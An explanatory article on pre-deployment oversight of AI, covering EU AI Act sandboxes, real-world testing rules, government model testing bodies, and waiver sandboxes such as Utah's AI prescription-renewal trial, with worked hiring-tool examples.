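# Regulatory Sandboxes and Mandatory Pre-Deployment Testing as Functions of an AI Agency

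## What a public body can do before an AI system is released

In pre-deployment oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a public body, or an organisation acting for one, examines an AI system before it reaches users. Governments mainly use two methods. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm develops or tries out a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, on terms they have both agreed. A testing mandate legally requires a system to be tested or audited before release. Some governments give this work to an AI agency, a public body whose main task is AI, whether it advises, tests, supervises or enforces. Others leave much of it to sectoral regulators, the existing authorities for fields such as medicines, finance or aviation, which deal with AI within their own fields.

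Sandboxes began in finance and mostly suit firms with a specific product. Government testing has developed around frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A rule written for a hiring tool can fit a frontier model badly, so the right rule depends largely on what a developer is releasing and to whom.

### What counts as release

A company usually releases a model by widening access in steps rather than on a single day, so a law has to attach its duties to one or more of those steps.

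The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines two events. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, "placing on the market" means making an AI system or a general-purpose model available in the Union for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either to a customer or for the provider's own use. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name. Researchers use "deployment" more broadly, to mean any use of a working system, inside or outside the company.

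Developers normally use an AI system internally before they release it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it, and distinguishes this from development, when the system is not yet operational. The internal version can be more dangerous than the public one. For their own research, companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and an internal research system may be able to run code on company servers or change production systems, which a public chatbot cannot do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the evaluation group Apollo Research, forecasts that the most advanced future systems will be used inside their developers first. An agency that tests a model in the week before its public launch may therefore be testing a system that the developer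 has already used for some time in a different configuration.

It is not entirely clear whether European law covers this stage. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that the phrase "own use" in the law's definitions suggests it does, with a narrow exception for systems that serve only scientific research and development. But the same definitions exclude general-purpose models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a company running an unreleased model in its own laboratory could try to rely on that exclusion.

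Developers often follow internal use with a limited release to selected partners, such as customers, outside researchers or a government tester. The developer knows who these partners are and can end their access. General release opens the model to anyone who accepts the terms, through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to the model. The model itself stays on computers that the developer controls.

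Publishing a model's weights is a different kind of step, because anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of models with published weights. It classes most such models as "open-weight" rather than open source because their developers withhold the training code and data.

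A developer who hosts a model can monitor and limit its use, revoke access, update the safeguards or shut the model down. Once someone downloads the model, the developer loses all of these controls over that copy, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Others can then remove the safety mechanisms, retrain the model for another purpose and share the result without the developer's knowledge. A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that open-weight models "cannot be retroactively closed".

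Capable models are also released with open weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a test that OpenAI ran before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model on questions about the practical know-how and troubleshooting relevant to biological risks. Publishing weights is irreversible, but that does not justify banning open-weight models, which also bring real benefits, including private local use, independent research and less dependence on a few suppliers. However, any check on an open-weight model has to come before publication to prevent much harm, whereas the developer of a hosted model can still act on a fault that a tester finds a month after release.

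### Evaluations, audits and permissions

Several words for checking an AI system circulate as if they were interchangeable, and they are not.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. An audit is an outside check of whether a developer's practices, records and claims meet a stated standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a demanding version in which auditors use deep access to non-public information to evaluate systems and practices against standards and verify the company's safety and security claims. An audit may include evaluations, but it also covers things that no test of the model would reveal, such as whether the company follows its own security rules.

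Conformity assessment is the EU procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before it is sold. Under the AI Act, it applies to "high-risk" systems, which are those in sensitive uses or in certain regulated products. For some systems the provider can do the assessment itself, while others require a notified body, a public or private organisation that an EU state has authorised to carry out assessments. The provider then applies a CE marking to declare that the system complies. This marking differs from a licence, which is permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful.

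Sandboxes and testing mandates are legal arrangements for some of the checking done before release. The AI Act's sandbox is a "controlled framework" in which a provider can develop, train, validate and test an innovative system for a limited time. The provider and the authority first agree on a sandbox plan that sets out the objectives, conditions, timetable and methods. Trials under real-world conditions do not count as placing the system on the market if they meet the Act's requirements, so a supervised trial on real people can take place before the full procedure is complete. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the provider did and what both sides learned.

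Suppose a start-up has built a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The start-up might run matched applications through the tool to check whether it ranks women below men with the same qualifications. An auditor might then examine the records of those tests and the start-up's advertising claim that the tool is fair. AI for employment is a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act, but according to the National Law Review, the duties for this group of systems now begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned. From then on, the start-up must complete a conformity assessment before it sells the tool. It can carry out the assessment itself, and no authority has to license the tool. The list of work for notified bodies in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, includes only biometric uses among the stand-alone high-risk ones.

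A start-up that is unsure what the law requires can apply to a sandbox, where the regulator explains how it interprets the rules while the design is still easy to change. According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025), the sandbox's exit report can serve as supporting evidence in later audits, but it does not replace the conformity assessment.

A large company's new frontier model has no single purpose, so evaluators have no obvious equivalent to testing whether the hiring tool does its job fairly and reliably. They instead look for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, and try to break the safeguards. Auditors would check whether the company had followed its published safety policy and protected the weights from theft. The Act requires conformity assessment only for high-risk systems, so the model itself does not need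 one, but a CV-screening product that the company later built on it would. A sandbox is also less useful here, because the main concern is what the model can do, and legal guidance does not settle that. A testing mandate would specify which models it covers and require the company to have them tested before release. If the company also needed the agency's approval to release a model, the mandate would amount to a licence.

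### Choice and compulsion

Entering a sandbox is usually voluntary, as it is under the AI Act. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Marcelin's research note for the European Parliament, lists greater legal certainty, regulatory learning and quicker access to the European market among the aims of these sandboxes. Firms that see no benefit stay out, and those that apply are presumably more willing to comply than the average firm, so sandboxes are a poor way to catch careless ones.

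Mandatory testing also covers companies that would not volunteer for a sandbox, and it can delay a release. These powers are its strength and also the main complaint against it, since a company loses sales and perhaps its lead over competitors for every week it waits. Governments also test frontier models by agreement with the developers. This testing is voluntary, like a sandbox, but the testers look for similar things as in mandatory testing.

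After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators were tightening supervision just as new firms began offering digital payments, blockchain products and automated investment advice. In 2016 the UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, opened the first regulatory sandbox. Buscemi and colleagues write that it let firms test new products under supervision, with temporary relief from certain requirements. Singapore, Australia and Bahrain soon followed the British model, and by the early 2020s more than 70 jurisdictions had sandboxes. Studies that Marcelin mentions suggest that sandboxes have raised venture investment in financial technology.

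The European Commission adopted the idea of a regulatory sandbox when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The term now covers two different schemes. A supervised sandbox, the kind the AI Act mainly provides for, gives participants guidance and protection from fines but leaves the law in force. A waiver sandbox suspends or modifies specified rules for the participant during the trial.

### The public bodies

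The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside government, not a regulator. It tests leading AI systems before and after launch, and its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. In July 2026 it moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

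The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its nearest American counterpart. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the US Department of Commerce, and focuses on national security. NIST's May 2026 statement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

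The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models across the Union. The EU's Omnibus also gave it sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and lets it run a sandbox for those systems.

Other AI systems are mainly the responsibility of national authorities. Each EU state has a market surveillance authority, which polices systems on the market, and a notifying authority, which designates and monitors the notified bodies. The start-up with the CV tool would therefore answer to a national authority if it built on another company's model, but a frontier developer selling the same kind of tool on its own model would answer to the AI Office. Each state must also have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027. Marcelin reports that Spain, whose authority is AESIA, opened its sandbox in 2025 with 12 high-risk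 systems.

### Degrees of authority

A body that tests AI systems may have the authority to advise the developer, publish its findings, require a response, delay a release or forbid it. A government can grant some of these powers without the others.

CAISI's agreements are advisory. NIST describes them as "driving voluntary product improvements", and a developer that dislikes the advice can release its model anyway. A purely advisory body depends on developers' goodwill, but it may get a good deal of access in return. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed.

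Publishing test results adds pressure from customers, journalists and legislators, but how much depends on what is published. When the British institute was new, the technology trade association techUK (2024) reported that the institute would publish selected results, withhold sensitive details and keep its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. The institute did not intend its evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe", so readers have to judge for themselves whether the results are reassuring.

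A tester with the power to require a response can make the developer hand over documents, open the model to inspection or explain what it will do about a finding. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A provider that refuses can be fined. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

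A public body can delay a release until a review ends or a set period runs out. The EU already does this for the minority of high-risk AI systems that need an outside conformity assessment. Where the AI Office supervises such a system, it is responsible for tests that must verify compliance before the system goes on sale, and notified bodies carry them out at the provider's expense. Any such scheme needs a rule for what happens to a release if reviewers miss the deadline. An understaffed agency would end up approving systems it has not finished reviewing if a missed deadline counts as consent, or blocking them if it counts as refusal.

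Full power to stop a release is the legal authority to forbid, delay or reverse a deployment. The European Commission holds part of this power. Under its text of *Article 93*, it may "request" that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, treats these requests as binding and gives the maximum fine behind them as 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Yet providers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a general-purpose model, so in most cases the Commission will use this power only after release. That may be soon enough for a hosted model, but if the weights have been published, an order to withdraw can stop the provider from offering further downloads without removing the copies that already exist.

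## How a supervised sandbox works under the EU AI Act

To use an AI sandbox in the EU, a firm applies, agrees on a plan and works under supervision for a period that ends with a written report. Articles 57 to 60 of the AI Act, as amended by the Omnibus in July 2026, set out this procedure. The European Commission adopted the detailed rules, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, on 10 November 2026. They appeared in the EU's Official Journal the next day, according to Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian database of EU law.

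The start-up with the CV-ranking tool is the kind of firm these rules are meant for.

### Applying for a place

The start-up must first work out which of the Act's risk classes its tool belongs to. Buscemi and colleagues, who divide the sandbox procedure into 29 activities, suggest that the authority help with this by running a helpdesk and providing a questionnaire. In their scheme, the maker of a minimal-risk system continues to use the helpdesk, while the maker of a high-risk system normally applies for a sandbox place that includes technical testing. A firm whose system the Act prohibits must stop or redesign it.

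Any provider within the Act's scope can apply, alone or with a partner such as an employer that plans to use the tool. The Commission's draft implementing act limited entry to systems that were not yet on the market or were undergoing significant modification, according to CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes*.

The authority then chooses among the applicants. The adopted act's recitals, which Europalov reproduces, direct it to consider a project's legal or practical difficulties and how much regulators and the rest of the sector could learn from it. It also weighs public benefit, maturity and novelty, and can take its own capacity into account. A project can be novel in ways other than its technology. CV-ranking software is hardly new, but an unusual safeguard against bias could still get the start-up admitted.

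The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, wanted stricter selection criteria. In comments on the draft, EDPS (2026) asked that the criteria also include the project's objectives and the scope of its activities, which the draft listed only as contents of the later sandbox plan. There is a good case for this, because otherwise an authority might not look closely at the scope until it negotiates the plan, after it has already admitted the firm.

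Under the European Commission's *Article 58*, applicants must get an answer within three months. A firm that the authority rejects can appeal, see its file and demand reasons. Three months is a long time for a start-up. If one that makes hiring tools applied on 2 August 2027, the deadline for every member state to have a sandbox, it might get its answer on 2 November, a month before the duties for those tools begin. It would then have to postpone its launch or do its conformity assessment without the sandbox's help.

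Small and medium-sized firms get priority if they meet the criteria and have an office or branch in the EU. They also participate for free, except for exceptional costs, which the authority must announce in advance. Larger companies may have to pay the cost of their participation. Buscemi and colleagues interpret free access as covering "at least" the core activities, which leaves some doubt about who pays for extensive technical testing.

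Authorities should also point small firms to outside help. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) counts more than 150 European Digital Innovation Hubs, which offer advice and training, and four large testing facilities that share over €220 million in public money across five years. Those facilities serve farming, health care, manufacturing and smart cities. None specialises in hiring software, so the start-up would depend on whatever experts the authority could find.

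### The plan and the protection it gives

Once admitted, the start-up agrees a sandbox plan with the authority. The plan might include testing whether the tool ranks women below equally qualified men and whether a recruiter can overrule it in practice. It would also list who runs the tests, when the project ends and which results would halt the work. If the project uses personal data, the authority must involve the data protection authority.

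The firm's legal protection depends on this plan. Under the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, authorities cannot impose administrative fines on a participant for infringing the AI Act as long as it keeps to the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. Protection under other laws is narrower. The start-up avoids a fine under data protection law only if the data protection authority actively took part in supervising the tool and gave guidance on how to comply.

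The protection covers only fines. A participant remains liable under EU and national law for damage the experiment causes to others, so a job applicant rejected because of a faulty ranking can still seek compensation. The authority also keeps its ordinary powers to order corrections.

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply once a product goes on sale, so a firm still developing its product has few of them to breach. Data protection law, however, applies from the moment the start-up loads the first real CV. The conditional protection under other laws may therefore matter more to the start-up than the protection under the AI Act itself. The Act's sentence on liability names "providers and prospective providers", but its sentence on fines names only prospective providers. A firm reworking a product already on sale would do well to ask the authority whether the protection from fines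 covers it.

Buscemi and colleagues write that an authority may also grant temporary derogations, for instance by letting a firm meet its documentation or logging duties in phases. Article 57 does not expressly grant this power. It requires authorities to use their discretion to support innovation, but "within the limits of the relevant law". An authority can probably be flexible about how a firm meets a duty, but it would need another legal basis to excuse the firm from it.

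### What the authority and the testers check

The technical assessment in Buscemi and colleagues' scheme has two parts. The authority inspects controls, meaning the procedures the firm should have in place. For the CV tool, these would include records of where the training data came from, a version history and a way for recruiters to overrule a ranking. Technical experts, typically from outside the authority, do the testing. They agree objectives with the firm, choose types of test, tie each one to a standard or published method, build the test environment, run the tests and write up the results for review with the authority. A firm with purely legal questions can skip the testing.

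Suppose the experts start with 1,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's first name, and the tool shortlists the top fifth of all 2,000. It picks 201 CVs with men's names and 199 with women's, so it is fair by that measure. The experts then try 1,000 pairs that differ only in an 18-month career break, and the tool picks 230 of the CVs without a break and 170 of those with one. Women take long breaks to care for children more often than men do, so the tool would rank women lower even if their names had no effect.

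Whether this is acceptable is a question of discrimination law, which further testing cannot settle. An employer might argue that recent experience matters for the job and that this justifies the effect on women. The authority, ideally with the national equality body, has to advise on how that law applies to the results.

Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, make the same point about bias in general: a system can meet established technical metrics while its makers overlook the legal implications of case law. Accuracy also needs interpreting. In their example, an object detector that is right 99 percent of the time may be good enough for a security camera with an alert system but unacceptable for detecting pedestrians from an autonomous car.

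Suppose the start-up removes career breaks from the ranking and the experts repeat the second test. The tool now picks 203 CVs without a break and 197 with one. The experts should also check that it still finds the candidates experienced recruiters would shortlist, because a tool that ranked people at random would pass both fairness tests.

Article 57 requires adequate mitigation of any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights found during development and testing. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority can suspend the testing or the start-up's participation, temporarily or permanently, and must inform the AI Office. Suspension does not in itself forbid the start-up to sell the tool later, but the authority would know what was wrong with it and would still have its usual enforcement powers.

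All this assumes that the authority can follow the tests, and many may not be able to. Landa-Oregi and colleagues report that national authorities have limited or no technical expertise in AI assessment, depending on the country. Outside experts have to build a new test environment for each use, collect tests from many sources and combine the results by hand. Landa-Oregi and colleagues think current practice cannot meet the growing demand.

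The account of what authorities, firms and experts need draws on the team's own work with industry partners, not on a survey. Both papers come largely from the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology, which is developing open-source software to make such assessments easier, and Landa-Oregi and colleagues leave the qualitative evaluation of their tool for later. The complaint is still easy to believe, because in the hiring example somebody had to think of the test that mattered, the one on career breaks, for that particular product.

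### Old CVs and new applicants

Invented CVs are of limited use. Suppose an employer offers the start-up 50,000 old applications. The applicants wanted a job and did not expect to help develop software, and data protection law restricts reusing personal data for a new purpose.

The European Commission's *Article 59* loosens this restriction inside a sandbox, but only for systems that serve a substantial public interest in one of the areas it lists. These are:

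- public safety and public health
- the environment and climate
- sustainable energy
- transport and critical infrastructure
- public administration and public services

Private hiring is not on the list, so the start-up has to find another legal basis for using the old applications or do without them. A public employment service that built the same tool might qualify under the last heading. Article 59 is therefore of little use for the typical business product, though it is much more useful for something like a hospital's system for detecting disease.

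A project that qualifies must still meet a long list of conditions. The developer must need the data to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymised or synthetic data must not be enough. It must keep the data in a separate, protected environment, and the work must not lead to any decision that affects the people the data is about. It cannot share personal data created in the sandbox with outsiders, and it must delete the data when its participation ends or the retention period runs out. The authority publishes a short summary of the project, which need not include sensitive law enforcement, border and asylum data. The European Commission's *Recital 140* adds that all other duties and rights under data protection law continue to apply.

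To try the tool on live applicants within a sandbox, the firm and the authority have to agree on specific terms and safeguards for the real-world test. Since the Omnibus, the sandbox plan includes the plan for real-world testing, so the firm no longer negotiates two separate documents.

The start-up could also run a real-world test without entering a sandbox. According to *Article 60*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amended provision, the firm sends a testing plan to the market surveillance authority of the country where the test will take place. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved. Where national law does not recognise approval by silence, the firm has to wait for authorisation.

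This missed-deadline rule favours the firm. An overstretched authority can let a trial on real people begin without anyone having read the plan. The defence of the rule is that the other safeguards apply whether or not the authority answers, and these are fairly strict. The version of the article in DATUREX's *Art. 60 AI Act*, which predates the Omnibus, sets them out:

- **Length:** a test can last six months, plus six more if the firm notifies the authority and explains why.
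- **Consent:** participants give informed consent, except in some law enforcement tests. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it, and can have their data deleted.
- **Reversibility:** people must be able to reverse or disregard what the system predicts, recommends or decides.
- **Oversight:** qualified staff supervise the test, and the authority can inspect it unannounced. The firm must report serious incidents, and if it cannot contain the problem at once, it has to suspend or end the test.

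The firm is liable for damage here too. A careless firm could still ignore these conditions for some time before an inspector arrived, as it could under any rule that treats a regulator's silence as approval.

Testing outside the sandbox under Article 60 is faster, since the authority may take three months just to decide whether to admit a firm to the sandbox. The start-up would choose the sandbox for the guidance, the protection from fines and the exit report, none of which Article 60 offers. A firm that already understands the law and only needs data from real users has less reason to apply.

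In a sensible trial of the CV tool, recruiters at two employers might shortlist applicants as usual for four months without seeing the tool's rankings, so the tool would not affect anyone's chances. The start-up would compare the rankings with the recruiters' shortlists afterwards. Applicants would still need to know about the trial and be free to refuse, but those who want the job may not feel free to refuse an employer's request. The employers could make refusal easier by letting the start-up collect consent and keeping the answers from their recruiters.

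The Omnibus also opened real-world testing to more industries. Article 60 used to cover only stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring. The Omnibus text on EUR-Lex extends it to AI in certain regulated products, including medical devices. A new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to permit such tests for a second group of products, which have their own sectoral rules. A state that permits them must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission, and the firm always needs an agreed testing plan. The Commission had said the car industry was one of those that would benefit from wider testing.

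### Leaving with a report

The start-up's exit report would record the two fairness tests, the change to the ranking, the repeat test and the trial with employers. The start-up can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully.

Neither document is an approval. The recitals of the implementing act state that leaving a sandbox gives no permission to sell the system and no "presumption of conformity", the legal assumption that a product meets the requirements. A firm that follows an official European harmonised standard does get that presumption for the requirements the standard covers, even if it has never taken part in a sandbox.

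The exit report has a weaker effect. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take it "positively into account", with the aim of speeding up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". The Act does not specify how much weight they must give it. A notified body could presumably accept a well-documented test instead of repeating it, but it could also decide that the test did not cover what it needs to assess.

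Even this benefit is smaller for a hiring tool, because the start-up assesses its own conformity and has no notified body whose review could be sped up. It can still include the test results in its technical documentation and rely on them when it declares that the tool complies. If a market surveillance authority later investigates a complaint, the firm can use the report to show what it tested and how it responded to the career-break problem. The report may also reassure employers, although the start-up cannot honestly advertise the tool as government-approved. Makers of medical devices and other products that need an outside assessment could save more time.

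The report can also become outdated, because it describes only the version that the experts tested. If the start-up retrains the tool six months later, the old figures may no longer hold. Buscemi and colleagues propose that authorities keep monitoring systems after they leave the sandbox, through compliance updates and repeated performance checks.

The Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states coordinate, can see the report only if the firm agrees, and both the firm and the authority must explicitly agree before it is published. These rules protect trade secrets and probably make firms more candid. But firms with embarrassing results have little reason to consent, so the published reports will tend to make the systems, and perhaps the sandboxes, look better than they are. National authorities must also send the AI Office and the Board annual reports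 that cover incidents and lessons learned, and put at least an abstract online. These annual reports may be the better source on what went wrong.

Participation has the same legal effect throughout the EU, so a report written in one country counts in the other 26. This saves small firms from repeating the exercise, but it also gives firms a reason to look for the most lenient authority. Marcelin warns that they might do so, particularly if some authorities have far more resources than others. The implementing act addresses this with common selection criteria and templates. These standardise the paperwork, but whether a given authority would have asked about career breaks still depends on its staff.

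### How many sandboxes exist

The original Act required every member state to have a working sandbox by 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed the deadline by a year. States can share a sandbox or join an existing one, provided their firms get equivalent coverage.

Few countries would have met the first deadline comfortably. Marcelin cites an August 2025 count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern, who found one sandbox in operation, in Spain. Five states were setting theirs up, four had announced plans and 16 had not communicated any, which accounts for 26 of the 27 member states. Three months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had described Denmark's sandbox as operational, so the two sources probably disagree about what qualifies as a sandbox under the Act. There seems to be no comparable count for late 2026. The Act requires the AI Office to maintain a public, up-to-date list of planned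 and existing sandboxes.

Some countries have tested the process first. Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, ran a simulated sandbox with the state of Hesse and the federal data protection commissioner. It took two medical AI systems through the process and published its final report in March 2026. EUSAiR, an EU-funded project, planned pilots for up to 90 use cases between October 2025 and June 2026. Such pilots give officials experience, but they aren't national sandboxes that any eligible firm can apply to.

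The AI Office is less certain to open its own sandbox at Union level. When the European Commission proposed the Omnibus, it wrote that the Office would set one up from 2028, but the final law provides only that the Office "may" do so.

This sandbox would cover most systems that a company builds on its own model or on a model from another company in the same group, as well as systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Small firms and slightly larger "small mid-cap" firms would have priority, but this may not matter much in practice because few small firms build their own general-purpose models or run very large platforms. The most likely applicants are big technology companies with a specific product to test.

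In December 2026 the member states agreed on common principles for regulatory sandboxes of all kinds, including those for AI. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that a sandbox in this broader sense can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, which goes further than the protection from fines in Article 57.

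## Sandboxes that suspend rules for a trial period

A waiver sandbox lets a firm do something the law would otherwise forbid, which goes further than the EU's protection from fines. The government chooses which rules to lift, usually for one firm and one product. In return, the firm accepts conditions, such as regular reports or review of its work by professionals. The rules apply again when the trial ends, unless the government extends it or changes the law.

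Utah has run such trials with AI through its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the state legislature created in 2024. The office signs "regulatory mitigation agreements" with firms. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, early partners included ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, whose product helps diagnose dental conditions.

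Texas has had a sandbox law since 1 January 2026, as part of its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. The state's Department of Information Resources runs the sandbox and must consult a new Texas Artificial Intelligence Council. Around August 2026, Government Technology reported that appointments to the council were still pending. Texas has a separate sandbox for companies that sell AI to public bodies.

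The other two schemes are proposals. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, a federal version, on 10 September 2025. LegisLetter's *S. 2750* lists no action after the bill's referral to committee the same day, and the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. The British government consulted on an "AI Growth Lab" until January 2026 and then folded the idea into a planned Regulating for Growth Bill, which also covers other technologies. In *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026), a press release of 7 September, HM Treasury promised that the new powers would be ready to use in 2027.

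### Utah's prescription trial

Doctronic, a company with an online health assistant, has an agreement with Utah that lets its software renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The text is public as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it in October 2025, although the word "draft" remains in the title.

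Utah's Division of Professional Licensing, the sectoral regulator, promises not to enforce the rules against practising without a licence when the software renews a prescription on the agreed terms. It also relaxes some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Each renewal still names a prescriber, but the Division will not discipline that person just for being named, provided they had no direct contact with the patient. All other laws still apply, including privacy and cybersecurity laws, and an injured patient can still sue.

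Suppose a woman in rural Utah has run out of her blood pressure tablets. She opens an account, proves her identity and photographs the old bottle. The software checks Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, for a more recent prescription. She then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, the software sends her pharmacy a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal marked as coming from an AI system.

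The patient must be told that she is dealing with AI, consent to take part and be able to ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can also refer the renewal to a doctor, and the software must do so when it finds conflicting information. The software can't start a new treatment or change an existing one. Controlled substances are excluded, but the more than 170 permitted drugs range from vitamins and hay fever tablets to blood thinners such as apixaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, where a mistaken renewal could do serious harm.

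Doctors review the software's decisions less closely as the trial grows:

- **First 250 patients:** a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- **Next 1,000 patients:** a doctor checks every decision afterwards.
- **All later patients:** doctors check a sample of 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

This order is sensible, but the first stage is too small to reveal rare errors. If the software made a dangerous mistake for one patient in every 1,000, the chance of at least one such case would be about 22 percent in the first 250 patients and about 71 percent in the first 1,250, and the reviewing doctor would still have to spot it. The agreement also sets no pass mark for moving from one stage to the next. Doctronic must report how often doctors agree with its software, but no particular figure would automatically stop the trial.

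Doctronic must send the Office monthly reports with numbers of approvals and refusals, complaints and a random sample of cases. The Office can also prescribe further safeguards or end the agreement at any time for any reason. Doctronic must have adequate financial resources, but the agreement does not specifically require insurance, so a patient who wins a lawsuit depends on the company's ability to pay.

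Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. Its AI and the clinician agreed on the leading diagnosis in 81 percent of cases and on the treatment plan in 99.2 percent. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study, and it did not test prescription renewals.

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter that it had learned of the trial agreement only after it was signed. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply the next day, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Doctronic's proposal had presented the trial as a chance for the board to learn and had promised to share the results with it. Consulting the board before signing the agreement would have taken the state little effort and might have produced a pass mark or a shorter list of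 drugs.

The software may also lack information that a doctor would have. It uses the bottle, the prescription record and the patient's answers, so a patient who forgets an abnormal blood test could get a renewal that her doctor would have refused. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), published in May, considered whether the trial should require access to patients' electronic health records. It compared the software with clinicians who have the information normally available when they renew prescriptions, which is a fairer test than comparing it with a doctor who has read the whole file.

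The agreement's first 12 months ended in October 2026. Doctronic could ask for one extension of up to 12 months, but it is not clear whether the Office granted one.

### Who can lift which rules

The four schemes differ most in who can overrule whom.

| Scheme | Who grants the waiver | What it cannot remove | Longest trial | Who can change the law permanently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | The AI office and the regulator concerned | Set in each agreement | 12 months plus one extension of up to 12, for Doctronic | State legislature |
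| Texas | The department and the regulator concerned | The Act's own prohibitions | 36 months, or longer for good cause | State legislature |
| SANDBOX Act | Federal agencies, with an appeal to the White House | Consumers' existing rights to sue for actual damages or an equitable remedy | 10 years | Congress, by a fast-track vote |
| AI Growth Lab | Undecided | Planned "red lines", such as safety and workers' protections | Undecided | Ministers, with parliamentary scrutiny |

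Utah's Office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it cannot grant relief alone and must work with the agency that regulates the industry. That agency can therefore refuse to lift a rule it considers essential. The agreement with Doctronic shows the limits of this safeguard, because the Division of Professional Licensing signed it while the medical board, which had the clinical expertise, knew nothing about it.

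Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, a participant can test an AI system without a state license or registration. The regulator that would normally be responsible must also approve the test, and the participant must report every quarter. The department cannot waive the Act's own prohibitions, which include deploying AI with the aim of encouraging people to harm themselves. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, lists "regulatory capture", meaning undue influence by technology companies, among the risks the council is supposed to evaluate. The department will not have that check until the state appoints the council.

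The U.S. Congress' *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would give the White House much more control. A firm would apply to the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, and the Office's director would send the application to each agency whose rules were involved. Each agency would have 90 days to decide, with one possible 30-day extension. If an agency missed the deadline, the director could presume it had no objection and proceed. A missed deadline could therefore suspend the safeguard itself, whereas approval by silence under the EU's Article 60 leaves the other safeguards for real-world tests in force.

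If an agency refused, the firm could appeal to the director, who could approve the waiver anyway. The director could also propose waivers, which other firms could then apply to use. If an agency refused a waiver the director had proposed, the director would apparently decide that appeal too. The bill covers federal agencies' rules and guidance, including rules that Congress specifically ordered an agency to make, so the director, a White House official, could suspend a protection for chosen firms even if Congress had required it.

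The firm would have to disclose the trial to consumers, report harmful incidents within 72 hours and send regular reports. But the bill defines "economic damage" narrowly, as tangible, physical harm to a consumer's property or assets. If an AI adviser persuaded someone to choose a bad pension, the loss might not count as economic damage, although the bill separately covers unfair or deceptive practices.

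The British proposal is less settled. In *AI Growth Lab* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked whether central government or a lead regulator for each field should run the trials. Each firm would get a licence with its own safeguards and restrictions, the Lab could end a trial at any time, and consumers would keep their rights to redress.

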